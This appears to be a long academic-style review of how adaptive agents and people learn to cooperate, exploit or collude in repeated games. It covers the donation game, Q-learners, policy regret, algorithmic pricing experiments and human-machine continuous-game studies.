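The refitting loop ended with the agent always defecting, and this policy is stable under refitting. Tit-for-tat earns the agent 10 points more but is not stable. If the person responds to tit-for-tat by cooperating unconditionally, defection becomes the agent's best response under an accurately refitted model. To get the extra 10 points, the agent has to keep playing tit-for-tat even though defection is the best response under its latest model.

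An agent that chose only by its own score would prefer the last policy in the table, which is a form of extortion. The calculation assumes that the person will accept almost nothing rather than refuse, and a later section covers how people and learners actually react. Comparing policies by their effects doesn't settle which outcome to aim for, so the agent also needs a rule for choosing among the many equilibria that repetition allows. One such rule, the Nash bargaining solution, would give the agent and the person 10 points each. At least one algorithm covered later aims for bargaining targets of this kind.

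The usual theory of learning loops does not supply such a rule. According to *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), researchers often define performative stability as a Nash equilibrium when several models learn from the same population. Permanent defection is a Nash equilibrium. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) analyses agents that predict their partners, improve their policy against the prediction and learn from the resulting play. It proves that, under standard assumptions, these agents have at least a local equilibrium and also an equilibrium in randomised strategies, but the existence of an equilibrium does not guarantee cooperation.

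The theory of Perdomo and colleagues also assumes that people respond to a given model the same way every time an agent deploys it. But people remember how an agent has treated them, so someone it has just exploited may not respond to tit-for-tat as a stranger would.

### The slower side leads

The comparison of policies assumed that the agent commits and the person responds. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) shows that the order depends on how fast each side adapts. If the agent keeps a policy for a long time, people can find their best response to it, and the agent leads. If the agent refits many times between changes in people's behaviour, people can take its reaction into account when they choose what to do, and they lead. Zrnic and colleagues mention ride-hailing drivers who logged off together, waited for the platform's algorithm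 to raise fares, and then logged back on.

Fast refitting does protect the agent from the crude exploitation in the earlier example. A person who keeps cooperating 80% of the time with an agent that always cooperates can expect 11 points in total. If the person defects instead, they get 3 points a round until the agent refits and nothing afterwards. With a refit after m rounds, that comes to

15 × (1 − 0.8^m),

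which exceeds 11 only if m is 6 or more. An agent that refits within five rounds makes this defection unprofitable.

A person with a cleverer strategy can still exploit the agent. The person can defect first, then return 42% of the agent's favours and give nothing after the agent defects. This makes r just high enough for cooperation to be the agent's best response. The person can expect 13.3 points and the agent almost none, as in the last row of the table but with the roles reversed. Refitting more often does not help the agent, because its model is already right.

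Following can be an advantage in other settings. Zrnic and colleagues analysed a decision-maker who uses linear regression to predict outcomes from features that people can alter to improve their predictions. In one case, the features have a true effect of size 1 and people can shift them by up to 2. When the decision-maker leads, its error beyond unavoidable noise is 0.4 and people raise their prediction by 0.4, but when people lead, the error falls to 0.25 and their gain rises to 0.5. People manipulate less when they lead because they know heavy manipulation would make the model give the features less weight.

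These results depend on the agent and the person adapting at very different speeds. Five rounds with one person leave little room for such a difference, so the theory is a much better fit for a company that serves thousands of people over many months.

### The cost of finding out

An agent that doesn't know q can find out by defecting on purpose. Carmel and Markovitch (1997), in *Exploration and Adaptation in Multiagent Systems*, found that adding exploration to an agent that models its rivals significantly improved its performance in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

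A test like this loses points against tit-for-tat and grim trigger, but if it reveals an unconditional cooperator, the agent can defect from then on and gain 5 points. In the similar experiment that Dal Bó and Fréchette surveyed, tit-for-tat and grim trigger were the most common strategies, and the estimated share of unconditional cooperators was zero. The agent would do better not to test partners like these.

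Exploration makes more sense after cooperation has broken down, because the agent can then explore by offering favours. Suppose it does so in two successive rounds. If the person plays tit-for-tat, cooperation resumes and the agent can expect to gain 7 points. If the person keeps defecting, the agent can expect to lose 1.8 points, allowing for the chance that the game ends before the second favour. The attempt is worthwhile if the chance that the person plays tit-for-tat is above about 20%.

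No method of exploring works with every partner. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, give a simple example. A player must choose one of two actions, and the partner expects a particular one. The player earns 2 points a round as long as they keep choosing it. After a single mismatch, the partner switches permanently to a safe option worth 1. A player who doesn't know which action the partner expects can do no better than guess, for an average of 1.5.

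Their main theorem covers more forgiving partners. A player who commits to an action with such a partner eventually gets that action's full long-run payoff, whatever happened before. Even then, in some games, no learning algorithm can do as well with every such partner as the best fixed action would. The partner can keep taking longer to respond, so the learner never observes an action long enough to know its value. An agent therefore has to assume something about how its partner adapts.

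An agent loses much less by exploring when the exploration does not hurt its partner. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot arm that a person steers towards one of two bottles. The robot rates one bottle as better, but at first it moves straight ahead between them to test whether the person will follow its lead. If they do, it guides them to the bottle it rates higher, and if they insist on the other one, it gives way. Teams with this robot performed better than teams with a robot that only adapted to the person, and people trusted the two robots about equally.

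### Training against partners that adapt

Perhaps the models are at fault, and an agent that had learned how people adapt would avoid these traps. *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea in Overcooked, a cooking game. Two players share a kitchen and have to prepare one of three recipes without talking. Each recipe needs an ingredient from each player, so they fail if they pursue different recipes.

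The training has levels, as in level-k reasoning. Level-0 players follow fixed, hand-designed policies. The researchers trained level-1 players to adapt to these and then froze them. They then trained a level-2 agent against a set of level-1 players, without telling it which one it was facing. Freezing each level stops the players from developing private signals together. This matters because agents that learned simultaneously succeeded in every episode with their training partners but in only 19% of episodes with unfamiliar ones.

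Practice with adaptive partners raised success rates substantially. Before nested training, five existing designs succeeded about 95% of the time with fixed partners, but only 35% to 56% of the time with unfamiliar adaptive ones. After it, they succeeded 68% to 92% of the time with adaptive partners. The researchers' own design improved from 63% to 82%.

The agents also divided the roles of leader and follower. Level-1 players, who had learned to adapt, usually waited to see what their partner was making. The level-2 agent learned to commit to a recipe first. It did so in about 80% of episodes, and when it led, its partner adopted its recipe 84% of the time.

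The result also held with people. Twenty-five participants each played ten episodes with the nested agent and ten with PACE, the strongest of the existing designs. They completed the dish in 79.6% of episodes with the nested agent and 52.0% with PACE. Their results improved from one episode to the next with the nested agent but stayed about the same with PACE.

Better models of adaptation help, at least when both players earn the same reward. An agent that leads its partner to a recipe in Overcooked cannot gain at the partner's expense, and the partner loses nothing by following. Biswas and colleagues leave games with only partly shared interests to future work.

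In the donation game, the same training could teach an agent to defect. If the game has ten rounds and the level-0 players use grim trigger, each level of training adds one step to the chain described earlier, so the level-2 agent learns to defect from the ninth round on.

When the game ends at a random time, the result depends on the level-0 players. If they all play tit-for-tat, the level-1 players may learn to cooperate unconditionally, and a level-2 agent trained against them will learn to exploit this. Adding some permanent defectors would teach level-1 players to stop helping anyone who defects in the first round. But none of their training partners would cooperate at first and later defect unprovoked, so training would not determine how they react to that. A level-2 agent might discover that a single favour at the start gets it help for the rest of the game.

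## Trial-and-error learners in repeated dilemmas, with each other and with people

An agent can also learn to play without modelling its partner. In Q-learning, which economists often study, a program estimates how many points each action will bring in the long run, usually picks the action with the higher estimate, and corrects the estimates as points come in. Nobody tells the program that a partner might repay a favour or punish a refusal, so it has to learn this from its payoffs.

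### What a Q-learner has to remember

The estimates form a table with a row for each situation, or state, and a column for each action. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the usual states are the four possible outcomes of the previous round, which makes eight entries. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the total points from taking action a in state s and playing well afterwards. Points in the next round count δ times as much as points now, so δ does the work of the continuation probability. After each round, the program updates only the entry it has just used:

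new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (points this round + δ × best estimate in the new state).

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far a single round moves the estimate.

Suppose δ is 0.8, α is 0.15 and the partner always plays tit-for-tat. After a round of mutual cooperation, the learner's estimate for defecting is 10 points. It defects, earns 3 and moves to a state where its best estimate is 7. The bracket equals 3 + 0.8 × 7 = 8.6, so the entry for defecting falls from 10 to 9.79. With enough repetitions it settles at 8.6, while the entry for cooperating settles at 10. The learner's estimates then reflect the punishment for defecting, although it has no concept of a partner.

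This works because defecting leads to a worse row of the table than cooperating does. If the learner remembers nothing, the table has one row, both actions lead back to it, and their estimates can differ only in the points from the current round. A learner that remembers only its own last move can discover that a tit-for-tat partner repays favours, but it cannot return them, because its choice cannot depend on what the partner did. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026) note in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* that early studies often gave learners only their own previous action. For both sides to reciprocate, each table has to include the partner's last move.

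Learners without memory sometimes cooperate. Geng and colleagues analysed two identical Q-learners in the one-shot donation game and found that pairs with optimistic initial estimates can settle into mostly cooperating, but only if they choose at random less than a fraction 1 − √(c/b) of the time, which is 42% for a cost c of 1 and a benefit b of 3. Defecting would still earn each of them more, but they experiment too little to estimate its value correctly.

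### Exploration and a partner that keeps changing

A Q-learner has to try both actions to fill in its table, so it picks one at random with probability ε. Programmers usually start ε near 1 and lower it over time.

Exploration makes a partner less responsive. A tit-for-tat player that explores at rate ε cooperates with probability 1 − ε/2 after a favour and ε/2 after a defection, so its responsiveness is 1 − ε. Giving is worthwhile only if 3δ(1 − ε) is greater than 1, which requires ε below 58% when δ = 0.8. At the start of training, both players move almost at random, so responsiveness is close to zero. They therefore learn to favour defection in all four states, and a pair that later cooperates has to unlearn this preference.

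The partner's strategy also changes during training. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026) treats each learner as facing, at any one moment, a fixed environment made up of the game and the other learner's current strategy, including its exploration. A learner with perfect information about this environment could move to its best response at every step. Q-learning therefore resembles a slow, noisy form of iterative modelling and can follow the same path, from tit-for-tat to unconditional cooperation and then to defection. A learner's Q-table also mixes old and new evidence, since some entries reflect how the partner behaved thousands of rounds earlier.

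Noise can also help. In simulations by Geng and colleagues, pairs that began by always defecting ended up playing win-stay-lose-shift, because chance fluctuations in their experience pushed them out of defection. But the conditions were very favourable, as a favour gave the recipient five times what the giver lost and δ was 0.999.

### Regret, and what the partner would have done

Researchers judge another family of learning algorithms by regret, the gap between what a learner earned and what it could have earned. The ordinary version, external regret, compares the learner's total with what the best single action, repeated in every round, would have earned against the partner's actual moves. A no-regret learner's average regret per round shrinks to zero.

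In the donation game, a learner can have no regret in the long run only if the share of rounds in which it cooperates falls to zero. Whatever the partner does, defecting earns 1 point more in that round than cooperating, so each favour adds 1 to the learner's external regret.

*Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) points out that this result rests on a restriction in external regret, which compares the learner only with constant actions. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) calls the measure inadequate for partners who adapt. Policy regret compares the learner with the best fixed policy, taking into account how partners would have responded to that policy. The two measures differ greatly over 100 rounds with a tit-for-tat partner, even if the only alternatives are always cooperating and always defecting.

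| Learner | Points | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 200 | 100 | 0 |
| Always defects | 3 | 0 | 197 |

A learner cannot keep both external regret and policy regret low by mixing the two actions. If it does k favours in T rounds, its external regret is k. It earns at most 2k + 3 points, so its policy regret is at least 2(T − k) − 3.

*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora et al., 2018) proves that the measures conflict in this way in some settings, but not when the other side is a self-interested player using a suitable learning algorithm of the same broad class. Two no-regret learners in the donation game end up defecting, and neither has any policy regret, because a partner of this kind would not have rewarded cooperation. Policy regret permits more outcomes than external regret, but it does not guarantee a cooperative one.

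A learner can keep policy regret low only if its partner eventually forgets the learner's past behaviour. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret* assumes that the partner's behaviour depends on a limited number of the learner's recent policies. Grim trigger breaks this assumption because it defects forever after a single defection by the learner.

### Q-learners and people in separate groups

*Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compares Q-learners with people in twelve versions of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Players earned 25 points each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 50 and the cooperator 12. Mutual cooperation paid each player 32, 40 or 48, depending on the version, and the probability of another round was 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 0.95. Cooperation could be an equilibrium in every version except the one where both the reward for cooperation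 and the continuation probability were lowest.

No person played against an algorithm in this study. Each pair of Q-learners trained together until neither had changed its strategy for 100 million rounds, or until a billion rounds had passed. The researchers then recorded 1,000 more rounds, and did this for 1,000 pairs in each version. The human data came from 240 new participants and several earlier experiments, in which people played each other and changed partners after every match. The table lists the share of cooperative choices among people first and among Q-learners second.

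| Continuation probability | Reward 32 | Reward 40 | Reward 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8%, 0% | 21%, 0% | 45%, 3% |
| 0.75 | 19%, 0% | 60%, 0.4% | 68%, 31% |
| 0.9 | 36%, 9% | 80%, 39% | 89%, 66% |
| 0.95 | 52%, 38% | 83%, 55% | 88%, 60% |

People cooperated more than the algorithms in all twelve versions of the game, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. It was clearest where cooperation was risky or could not be an equilibrium. But it was largest at a reward of 40 and a continuation probability of 0.75, where cooperating is a reasonable choice. Against a partner equally likely to play grim trigger or always defect, grim trigger earns about 124 points on average and always defecting about 113. In this version, people cooperated in most of their choices, while the algorithms almost never did.

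More exploration made cooperation rates more extreme. With the standard settings, the programs tried each entry of the table at random about 20 times. When Kasberger and colleagues raised this to 1,000, cooperation at a continuation probability of 0.95 rose to 85% and 91% for the two higher rewards, slightly above the human rates. With a reward of 32, cooperation fell from 38% to 8%. With this much exploration, the programs cooperated more than people only where the incentives were strongest.

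No single learning rate works everywhere either. In research that Zheng and colleagues review, two Q-learners cooperated most when they gave a lot of weight to both past experience and future points, which suggests a low learning rate (α). But in Kasberger and colleagues' study, when rewards and continuation probabilities were high, about 70% of Q-learners always defected at the lowest learning rate, compared with about 20% at higher ones. Differences in exploration may explain the disagreement, since the learners in the reviewed research explored at a constant low rate, while those in Kasberger and colleagues' study explored less over time.

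People and algorithms also cooperated in different ways. In the most favourable versions, tit-for-tat, grim trigger and close variants accounted for 83% to 95% of human play. Many Q-learners instead learned win-stay-lose-shift or what Kasberger and colleagues call win-shift-lose-shift, which cooperates only after both players have defected. Two players using win-shift-lose-shift alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. When the reward was 48 and the continuation probability 0.95, 64% of the algorithms learned this strategy.

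In the donation game, this pair would average 1 point a round each, half of what steady cooperation earns. A partner who always defected would earn 1.5 points a round against the strategy and leave it with −0.5. Kasberger and colleagues suggest how algorithms learn such an exploitable strategy. After a long spell of mutual defection, both programs may lower their estimate of the value of defecting until it falls below that of cooperating. If they switch at about the same time, the reward reinforces the change, and they may stop exploring before either learns that defecting at that point would earn more.

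The training could have favoured the algorithms, because each kept the same partner throughout, while people played with strangers. When the researchers rematched the algorithms within groups of ten, cooperation stayed below 10% except in the two most favourable versions. Win-shift-lose-shift disappeared, and most of the remaining cooperation came from grim trigger. Playing with strangers therefore does not explain why people cooperated more.

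### People and algorithms in the same market

Werner (2025), in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, put people and trained Q-learners in one game. Two or three sellers offered the same product to 60 simulated buyers, and each chose a whole-number price from 0 to 5. Each buyer bought one unit from the cheapest seller if the price was 4 or less. Sellers tied for the lowest price split the sales equally. After each round, there was a 95% chance of another.

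Cooperation here means that all the sellers keep the price high, at the expense of the buyers, who have no way to retaliate. If every seller charges 4, the buyers spend 240 in total, compared with 60 at a competitive price of 1.

The algorithms had learned by playing each other in simulations. Werner chose one that was profitable, hard to exploit and able to resume cooperation after a deviation, and then stopped it from learning further, so only the people in the mixed markets could adapt. The algorithm charged 4 if all sellers had charged 4 or all had charged 1 in the previous round. Otherwise, it almost always charged 1. This is a version of win-stay-lose-shift. The people knew which sellers used an algorithm but not its rule.

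| Sellers in the market | Average price |
|---|---|
| Two people | 2.48 |
| One person, one algorithm | 2.61 |
| Two algorithms | 3.97 |
| Three people | 1.86 |
| Two people, one algorithm | 1.32 |
| One person, two algorithms | 2.48 |
| Three algorithms | 2.26 |

Each row comes from a different set of markets. With two sellers, replacing one person with the algorithm did not significantly change the price, but replacing both raised it almost to the maximum.

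The average for mixed pairs combines people who played very differently. Werner estimated from play in the last match that 61% always cooperated with the algorithm, 10% always charged 1 and 29% exploited its return to cooperation after punishing them. The exploiters charged 3 in the round when the algorithm returned to 4, took all the sales, and then charged 1 while it punished them.

With two sellers, this exploitation earned an average of 105 points, 180 in one round and 30 in the next, which was less than the 120 from steady cooperation. Against two algorithms it earned more than cooperating, with an average of 100 (180, then 20) compared with 80. Even so, the estimated share of exploiters stayed at 29%, and 48% still cooperated every time, which was a workable response to the algorithm but not the best one.

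Prices were lowest when two people faced one algorithm. To restore the high price, both people had to charge 4 in the same round as the algorithm, and most groups failed to coordinate. The algorithm's strategy seems to matter, since Werner cites an earlier experiment by Normann and Sternberg in which a tit-for-tat algorithm raised prices in markets with two people.

*Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025) let participants in two-seller markets choose whether to use the same program. One group could hand over all pricing for a whole match, another could take the program's recommendations and override them, and a third had no program. More people adopted the program if they could override it, but adoption declined with experience in both groups. Handing over control led to the highest prices in the first match. By the fifth, prices were higher in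 the group without the program than in either group that could use it. Normann and colleagues attribute this to people overriding the recommendations and undercutting the program's price.

One human seller might break up a price agreement between algorithms because keeping to it adds to the seller's regret. Against a competitor who charges 4, a seller earns 120 points by matching the price and 180 by charging 3, so each round of matching adds 60 to the seller's external regret relative to always charging 3. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025) models a person who leaves such an agreement for a no-regret strategy. It proves upper limits on the prices that can persist, assuming that each AI seller's strategy earns at least as much as the same kind of defection would.

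The same paper cites work that constructs two-seller equilibria in which prices stay high even though one seller has no regret. This is possible because the best price depends on what the competitor charges, whereas in the donation game defecting is best whatever the partner does. Werner's participants were not no-regret learners, since most of those in two-seller markets kept matching the algorithm's high price. Replacing one of two algorithms with a person still lowered the average price from 3.97 to 2.61, but replacing one of three had no significant effect.

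### Fast and slow learners in a population

Learners that fail in pairs can succeed in a large group. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 learners who all played each other in a donation game, where the giver of a favour lost half as much as the recipient gained. Each learner's strategy was a pair of probabilities, one for cooperating after a favour and one for cooperating after a defection. At every step, all learners adjusted both probabilities in the direction that raised their own average payoff fastest, and their learning rates set the size of the adjustment.

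The whole population ended up always defecting when everyone had the same learning rate, but it moved to generous tit-for-tat when the rates varied widely. Players using this strategy almost always return a favour, and they forgive a defection with a probability of about 1 − c/b, which was one half here.

At first, giving did not pay, so everyone became less cooperative and soon almost nobody forgave a defection. But some slow learners in the varied population had not yet moved far from their starting strategies and still returned most favours. There were enough of them to make giving worthwhile for others, and cooperation recovered. Wolfe and Plotkin tested this explanation by changing the learning rates once forgiveness had collapsed. The varied population still reached cooperation when all its members were switched to one low rate, and the uniform population still ended in defection when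 its members were switched to different rates. The outcome therefore depended on how many reciprocators had survived the decline.

Cooperation also recovered from disruption when learning rates varied within a population. In 500 simulations, the researchers disturbed some members' strategies after the population had reached generous tit-for-tat, and it recovered every time. Populations with a single learning rate never recovered. In groups of only ten, the results were mixed even when learning rates varied.

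A single pair has no such group of slow-learning reciprocators. Wolfe and Plotkin note that two selfish learners of this type usually end in mutual defection, and some researchers have responded by designing learners that anticipate how the partner will learn. Random noise in the updates led to cooperation in a large population with uniform learning rates, but not in an isolated pair. The result therefore gives no reason to expect an agent and a person to start returning favours just because one learns faster. Experiments with one person and one machine have to test the effect of learning speed directly.

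## A machine and a person adjusting to each other in continuous games

Learning speed does matter when one person plays one machine. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023) tested this at the University of Washington in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*. (*Scientific Reports* published a later version in 2025.) In their continuous game, each side picks a point on a scale and can change it at any moment, rather than deciding whether to do a favour. The researchers used the same game in their three main experiments but gave the machine a different learning algorithm in each.

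### One bar and two costs

Participants moved a mouse or a finger sideways across a browser window. Their position, h, ran from −1 at the left edge to 1 at the right. The machine chose a number m, which the person never saw, and could update it 60 times a second. A bar on the screen showed the person's current cost, which depended on both h and m, and the instructions were to keep the bar as small as possible.

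The two cost functions were

person's cost = ½h² + (7/30)m² − ⅓hm + (2/15)h − (22/75)m + 12/125

machine's cost = ½m² + h² − hm.

The person's cost is 0 at h = 0.1 and m = 0.7, where the machine's cost is 0.185. The machine's cost is 0 when h and m are both 0. Neither can reach its optimum alone, because each controls only one of the two numbers.

Chasnov and colleagues chose the coefficients so that different solution concepts would predict different outcomes. The costs below follow from the two formulas.

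| Equilibrium | What defines it | h | m | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Each side best-responds to the other's current choice | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Stackelberg, person leading | The person allows for the machine's best response | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Consistent conjectural variations | Each side correctly predicts how the other reacts, and best-responds to that reaction | 0.276 | 0.373 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
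| Reverse Stackelberg, machine leading | The machine commits to a rule for reacting to the person, who best-responds to the rule | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

Twenty people took part in each experiment, and nobody took part in more than one. They received $2 each, however well they did.

### Seven speeds of adjustment

For any given h, the machine's cost is lowest when m equals h. In the simplest algorithm, gradient descent on actions, the machine moves m step by step in the direction that lowers its cost:

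new m = m − α(m − h).

Each update closes a fraction α of the gap between m and h. Chasnov and colleagues tested seven values of α, from 0 to 1. When α was 0, the machine stayed at −0.2, its Nash choice, and when α was 1, it copied the person immediately.

The person's best position depends on this speed. If m stays at −0.2, the person's cost is lowest at h = −0.2. If m always equals h, the person's cost becomes 0.4h² − 0.16h + 0.096, which is lowest at h = 0.2.

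People can find either point without knowing the formulas, by moving the cursor and watching the bar. When α is 0.3, the machine closes 88% of the gap in a tenth of a second, so the bar shows the combined effect of the person's move and the machine's reaction. When α is 0.003, the machine closes only about 16% of the gap in a full second, so the person mostly sees the effect of their own move with m unchanged.

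Each person played two 40-second trials at each speed. The researchers sometimes swapped left and right so that nobody could memorise the best position. At α = 0, people's positions differed significantly from the Stackelberg prediction but not from the Nash one. At α = 1, they differed significantly from the Nash prediction but not from the Stackelberg one. A faster machine therefore helped the person, whose predicted cost falls from 0.144 at α = 0 to 0.080 at α = 1, while the machine's predicted cost is the same at both speeds. This agrees with the theory of Zrnic and colleagues, in which the slower side leads.

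Chasnov and colleagues note that if both players follow a simple gradient that treats the other's action as fixed, their resting points are the same whatever their speeds. Speed did matter here, so people must have been responding to the total change in the bar, including the part caused by the machine.

The test at the slow end is weaker than it sounds, because a machine with α = 0 does not adapt at all. Isa, Wu and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence in *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game*. They extended the game so that the person, the machine or both controlled two numbers, and tested each version on 30 people. When both controlled two numbers, people ended up near the Nash equilibrium at α = 0.001, about halfway between the two equilibria at 0.01, and near the Stackelberg equilibrium at 0.1.

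The machine's cost was close to zero at the middle speed because its optimum in this game lies roughly halfway between the two equilibria. A designer could therefore have brought people to the optimum just by tuning the speed. This depends on where the researchers put the optimum, and it may not be possible in other games.

Isa and colleagues also gave 30 other people a display with a grid of 49 dots around the cursor, showing what their cost would be at nearby positions if the machine's choice stayed the same. Outcomes moved towards the Nash equilibrium, and at the middle speed people's costs went up. The dots were accurate at each moment, but anyone who followed them was ignoring the machine's reaction. The effect of a machine's speed therefore depends on what people can see. People who see only the combined result can end up leading without meaning to, and giving them more detailed information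 can leave them worse off.

### Estimating how the person reacts

A machine can also try to learn how the person reacts to it. In the second experiment, the machine followed the rule m = Lh, starting with L = 1, which means copying the person. In one trial of each pair, the machine added a small constant to m, and the person's position shifted in response. Dividing the change in h by the change in m gave an estimate of the person's reaction, s, which is the continuous counterpart of responsiveness in the donation game.

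The machine then calculated its best response to a person who reacts in this way:

new L = (1 − 2s)/(1 − s).

It used the new slope in the next pair of trials, estimated s again, and continued for ten pairs. This is iterative modelling, like the earlier examples of refitting, but with real people.

In economics, a conjecture is a belief about how the other side will react. In a consistent conjectural variations equilibrium, both sides' conjectures are correct and each side's behaviour is optimal given its own conjecture. Chasnov and colleagues proved that if people best-respond, refitting converges to such an equilibrium in this game, with the machine's slope settling at about 1.35. Near that point, each round of refitting roughly halves the remaining distance.

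In the first round, L is 1 and theory predicts that s is −0.2, so h falls by 0.2 for every unit m rises. The formula then raises L to 1.17. If the person kept reacting along the same line, this would lower the machine's cost from 0.0200 to 0.0195.

But the person adapts to the new rule. Moving right raises m by more than it did before, and the person benefits from a higher m, so their best position shifts from 0.2 to 0.244. The machine's cost rises to 0.031. Further refits steepen the slope and raise the machine's cost until it reaches 0.043. Meanwhile, the person's cost falls from 0.080 to 0.060.

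The experiment's results largely matched this prediction. By the last pair, the slopes of the machine's rule and of people's reactions both differed significantly from their Stackelberg values, and neither differed significantly from the predicted equilibrium. The positions had moved significantly beyond the Stackelberg point but were still significantly short of the predicted equilibrium. The machine's costs rose because none of its best responses accounted for how the person would react to the new rule. Inaccurate modelling does not explain the rise, since the machine's estimates of people's reactions matched the theory throughout.

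### Adjusting the rule itself

In the third experiment, the machine did not model the person at all. It again played m = Lh in pairs of trials, but this time the two trials had slightly different slopes. The machine compared its own cost in the two trials and changed L in the direction that lowered it:

new L = L − 2 × (cost with slope L + Δ − cost with slope L)/Δ,

where Δ is the difference between the slopes. Chasnov and colleagues call this gradient descent in policy space. Because the person has time to adapt during each trial, the comparison includes the person's response to the rule.

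The machine now looks for a reverse Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the leader commits to a rule for reacting to the follower, as a player might commit to tit-for-tat.

The machine does best if the person chooses h = 0, and a slope of 5/11 gives the person a reason to do so. Starting from h = 0 and m = 0, a small increase in h directly raises the person's cost at a rate of 2/15 per unit of h. It also raises m, which lowers the person's cost at a rate of 22/75 per unit of m. If m rises by 5/11 of a unit for each unit of h, the two effects cancel. The person then gains nothing by moving in either direction, and the machine gets the outcome it would choose if it controlled both numbers.

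People began near the Stackelberg point, and by the tenth pair they had moved significantly away from it, towards 0. Their final positions did not differ significantly from the machine's optimum, and the machine's final cost was not significantly above its minimum, though both results were close to the 0.05 threshold (P = 0.07 for each). The slopes were still significantly steeper than 5/11 (about 0.455), possibly because the machine needed more trials. Even with perfect measurements, the slope would have fallen only to about 0.47 by the tenth pair.

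Chasnov and colleagues describe 20 participants in this experiment, but the t-values and P-values they report are consistent with each other only if the tests used about ten data points. A larger sample could have revealed a significant gap between people's final positions and the machine's optimum.

Other experiments support this pattern. People also ended up near the machine's optimum when the machine started with a slope of 0, which puts the person's best position on the other side of the target. When the researchers moved the machine's optimum to nine different places, play shifted there too. They repeated all three main experiments with a different kind of cost function, and outcomes moved in the predicted directions.

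### The same behaviour with different results

In all three experiments, people looked for the position that made the bar smallest, given how the machine reacted. The position they reached depended on the machine's assumptions and objective. Their predicted cost was 0.144 with a machine that never moved, 0.080 with one that copied them, 0.060 with one that estimated their reactions and best-responded, and 0.096 with one that adjusted its rule to lower its own cost.

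The last of these machines did better than the copying machine it started from and the machine that estimated reactions, but the person did worse with it than with either. Still, both sides have lower costs at the machine's optimum than at the Nash equilibrium. A machine that pursues only its own interest can leave a person better off than one that never adapts, though in this game it leaves them worse off than one that simply follows.

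The experiments also support the earlier distinction between a policy that is stable under refitting and one that is good for the agent. Refitting more than doubled the machine's predicted cost, whereas comparing rules by their effects brought its cost almost to zero. This time the difference appears in real people's behaviour, though they had only a few minutes to adapt.

### Finding the person's optimum

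The machine can use the same kind of probing to help. In *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum* (Isa, Ratliff and Burden, 2025), the person and the machine have the same cost function, but only the person gets any information about it, while the machine observes only the two sides' actions. The researchers have in mind devices such as exoskeletons, which are meant to reduce the effort of walking but may have no direct measure of that effort.

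The person chooses a number h, and the machine chooses a number m. Their shared cost is ½h² + ½m², which is lowest when both numbers are 0. The machine starts with a guess about the best h and m, and improves it over ten rounds of two trials each.

Suppose the machine's current guess is 0 for h and 0.6 for m. In one trial, it holds m at 0.6, and the person goes to h = 0, which confirms the guess for h. In the other trial, the machine plays m = h + 0.6, so m moves with h. The person's cost would be 0.18 if they stayed at 0, so they move to −0.3, which lowers m to 0.3 and halves the cost to 0.09. Their willingness to leave the best h to lower m shows that the machine's guess for m was too high. The machine adopts 0.3 as its new guess and repeats the process, halving the error each time.

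Isa and colleagues tested this on 140 people. Eighty played a version in which each side controlled one number, with ten people for each of eight starting guesses. Twenty played each of the three other versions, in which one or both sides controlled two numbers. The machine's guesses approached the optimum in all four versions, and in the simplest one they closely followed a simulation of people who best-respond.

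The cost function makes the machine's task fairly easy, because the best h is the same whatever m is. Isa and colleagues mention that pilot experiments also worked with the cost functions from the earlier studies, but they do not report the data. They chose the cost function themselves and displayed it to participants, so they have not yet shown that the algorithm can find what a person actually prefers.

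Because the cost is shared, the person has no reason to mislead the machine, and the machine gives up nothing by helping. If their interests differed, the person would have a reason to mislead the machine and could do so, for example, by exaggerating their movements to make its guess overshoot. The algorithm's success, like the results from the cooking game, is therefore evidence about coordination and does not involve an exchange of favours.

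### Favours that nobody could see

The game with two different costs contains something like an exchange of favours. If the person stays at 0.05 and the machine at 0.2, the person's cost is 0.051 and the machine's is 0.0125. Each cost is lower than it would be at the Nash equilibrium, the Stackelberg equilibrium with the person leading, or the consistent conjectural variations equilibrium.

Each side gives something up to keep this arrangement going. The person could gain 0.007 by moving to −0.067, but the machine would lose 0.025. The machine could gain 0.011 by copying the person's position, but the person would lose 0.038. By staying put, each gives the other more than three times what it gives up, much as in the donation game. Chasnov and colleagues observe that both sides could do better at every equilibrium their algorithms approach except the machine's optimum. None of the algorithms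 searches for these improvements.

In the experiments described in Chasnov's *Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning Under Bounded Rationality* (2024), neither side had any information about the other's cost, and people never observed the machine's choices. If the machine had done the person a favour, the bar displaying the person's cost would have become shorter, but nothing would have shown that the machine had given anything up. The person also could not have known which position would return the favour. And since the instructions were to keep the bar small, anyone who deliberately accepted a taller one would have been doing the task wrong. The experiments show that people are good at minimising a displayed cost while a machine reacts to them, but not whether people would be generous to a machine or punish one that took advantage of them.

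The lack of information also protected the machine from strategic people. In the policy experiment, the machine made its slope flatter because flatter slopes lowered its own cost. A person who understood this could have moved further from 0 whenever the slope was flatter, accepting a taller bar for a few trials. The machine's cost would have risen in those trials, so the algorithm would have made the slope steeper again, to the person's benefit. This would be shaping, which researchers have studied mostly between artificial learners. But the person would have needed to know which trials had the flatter slope.

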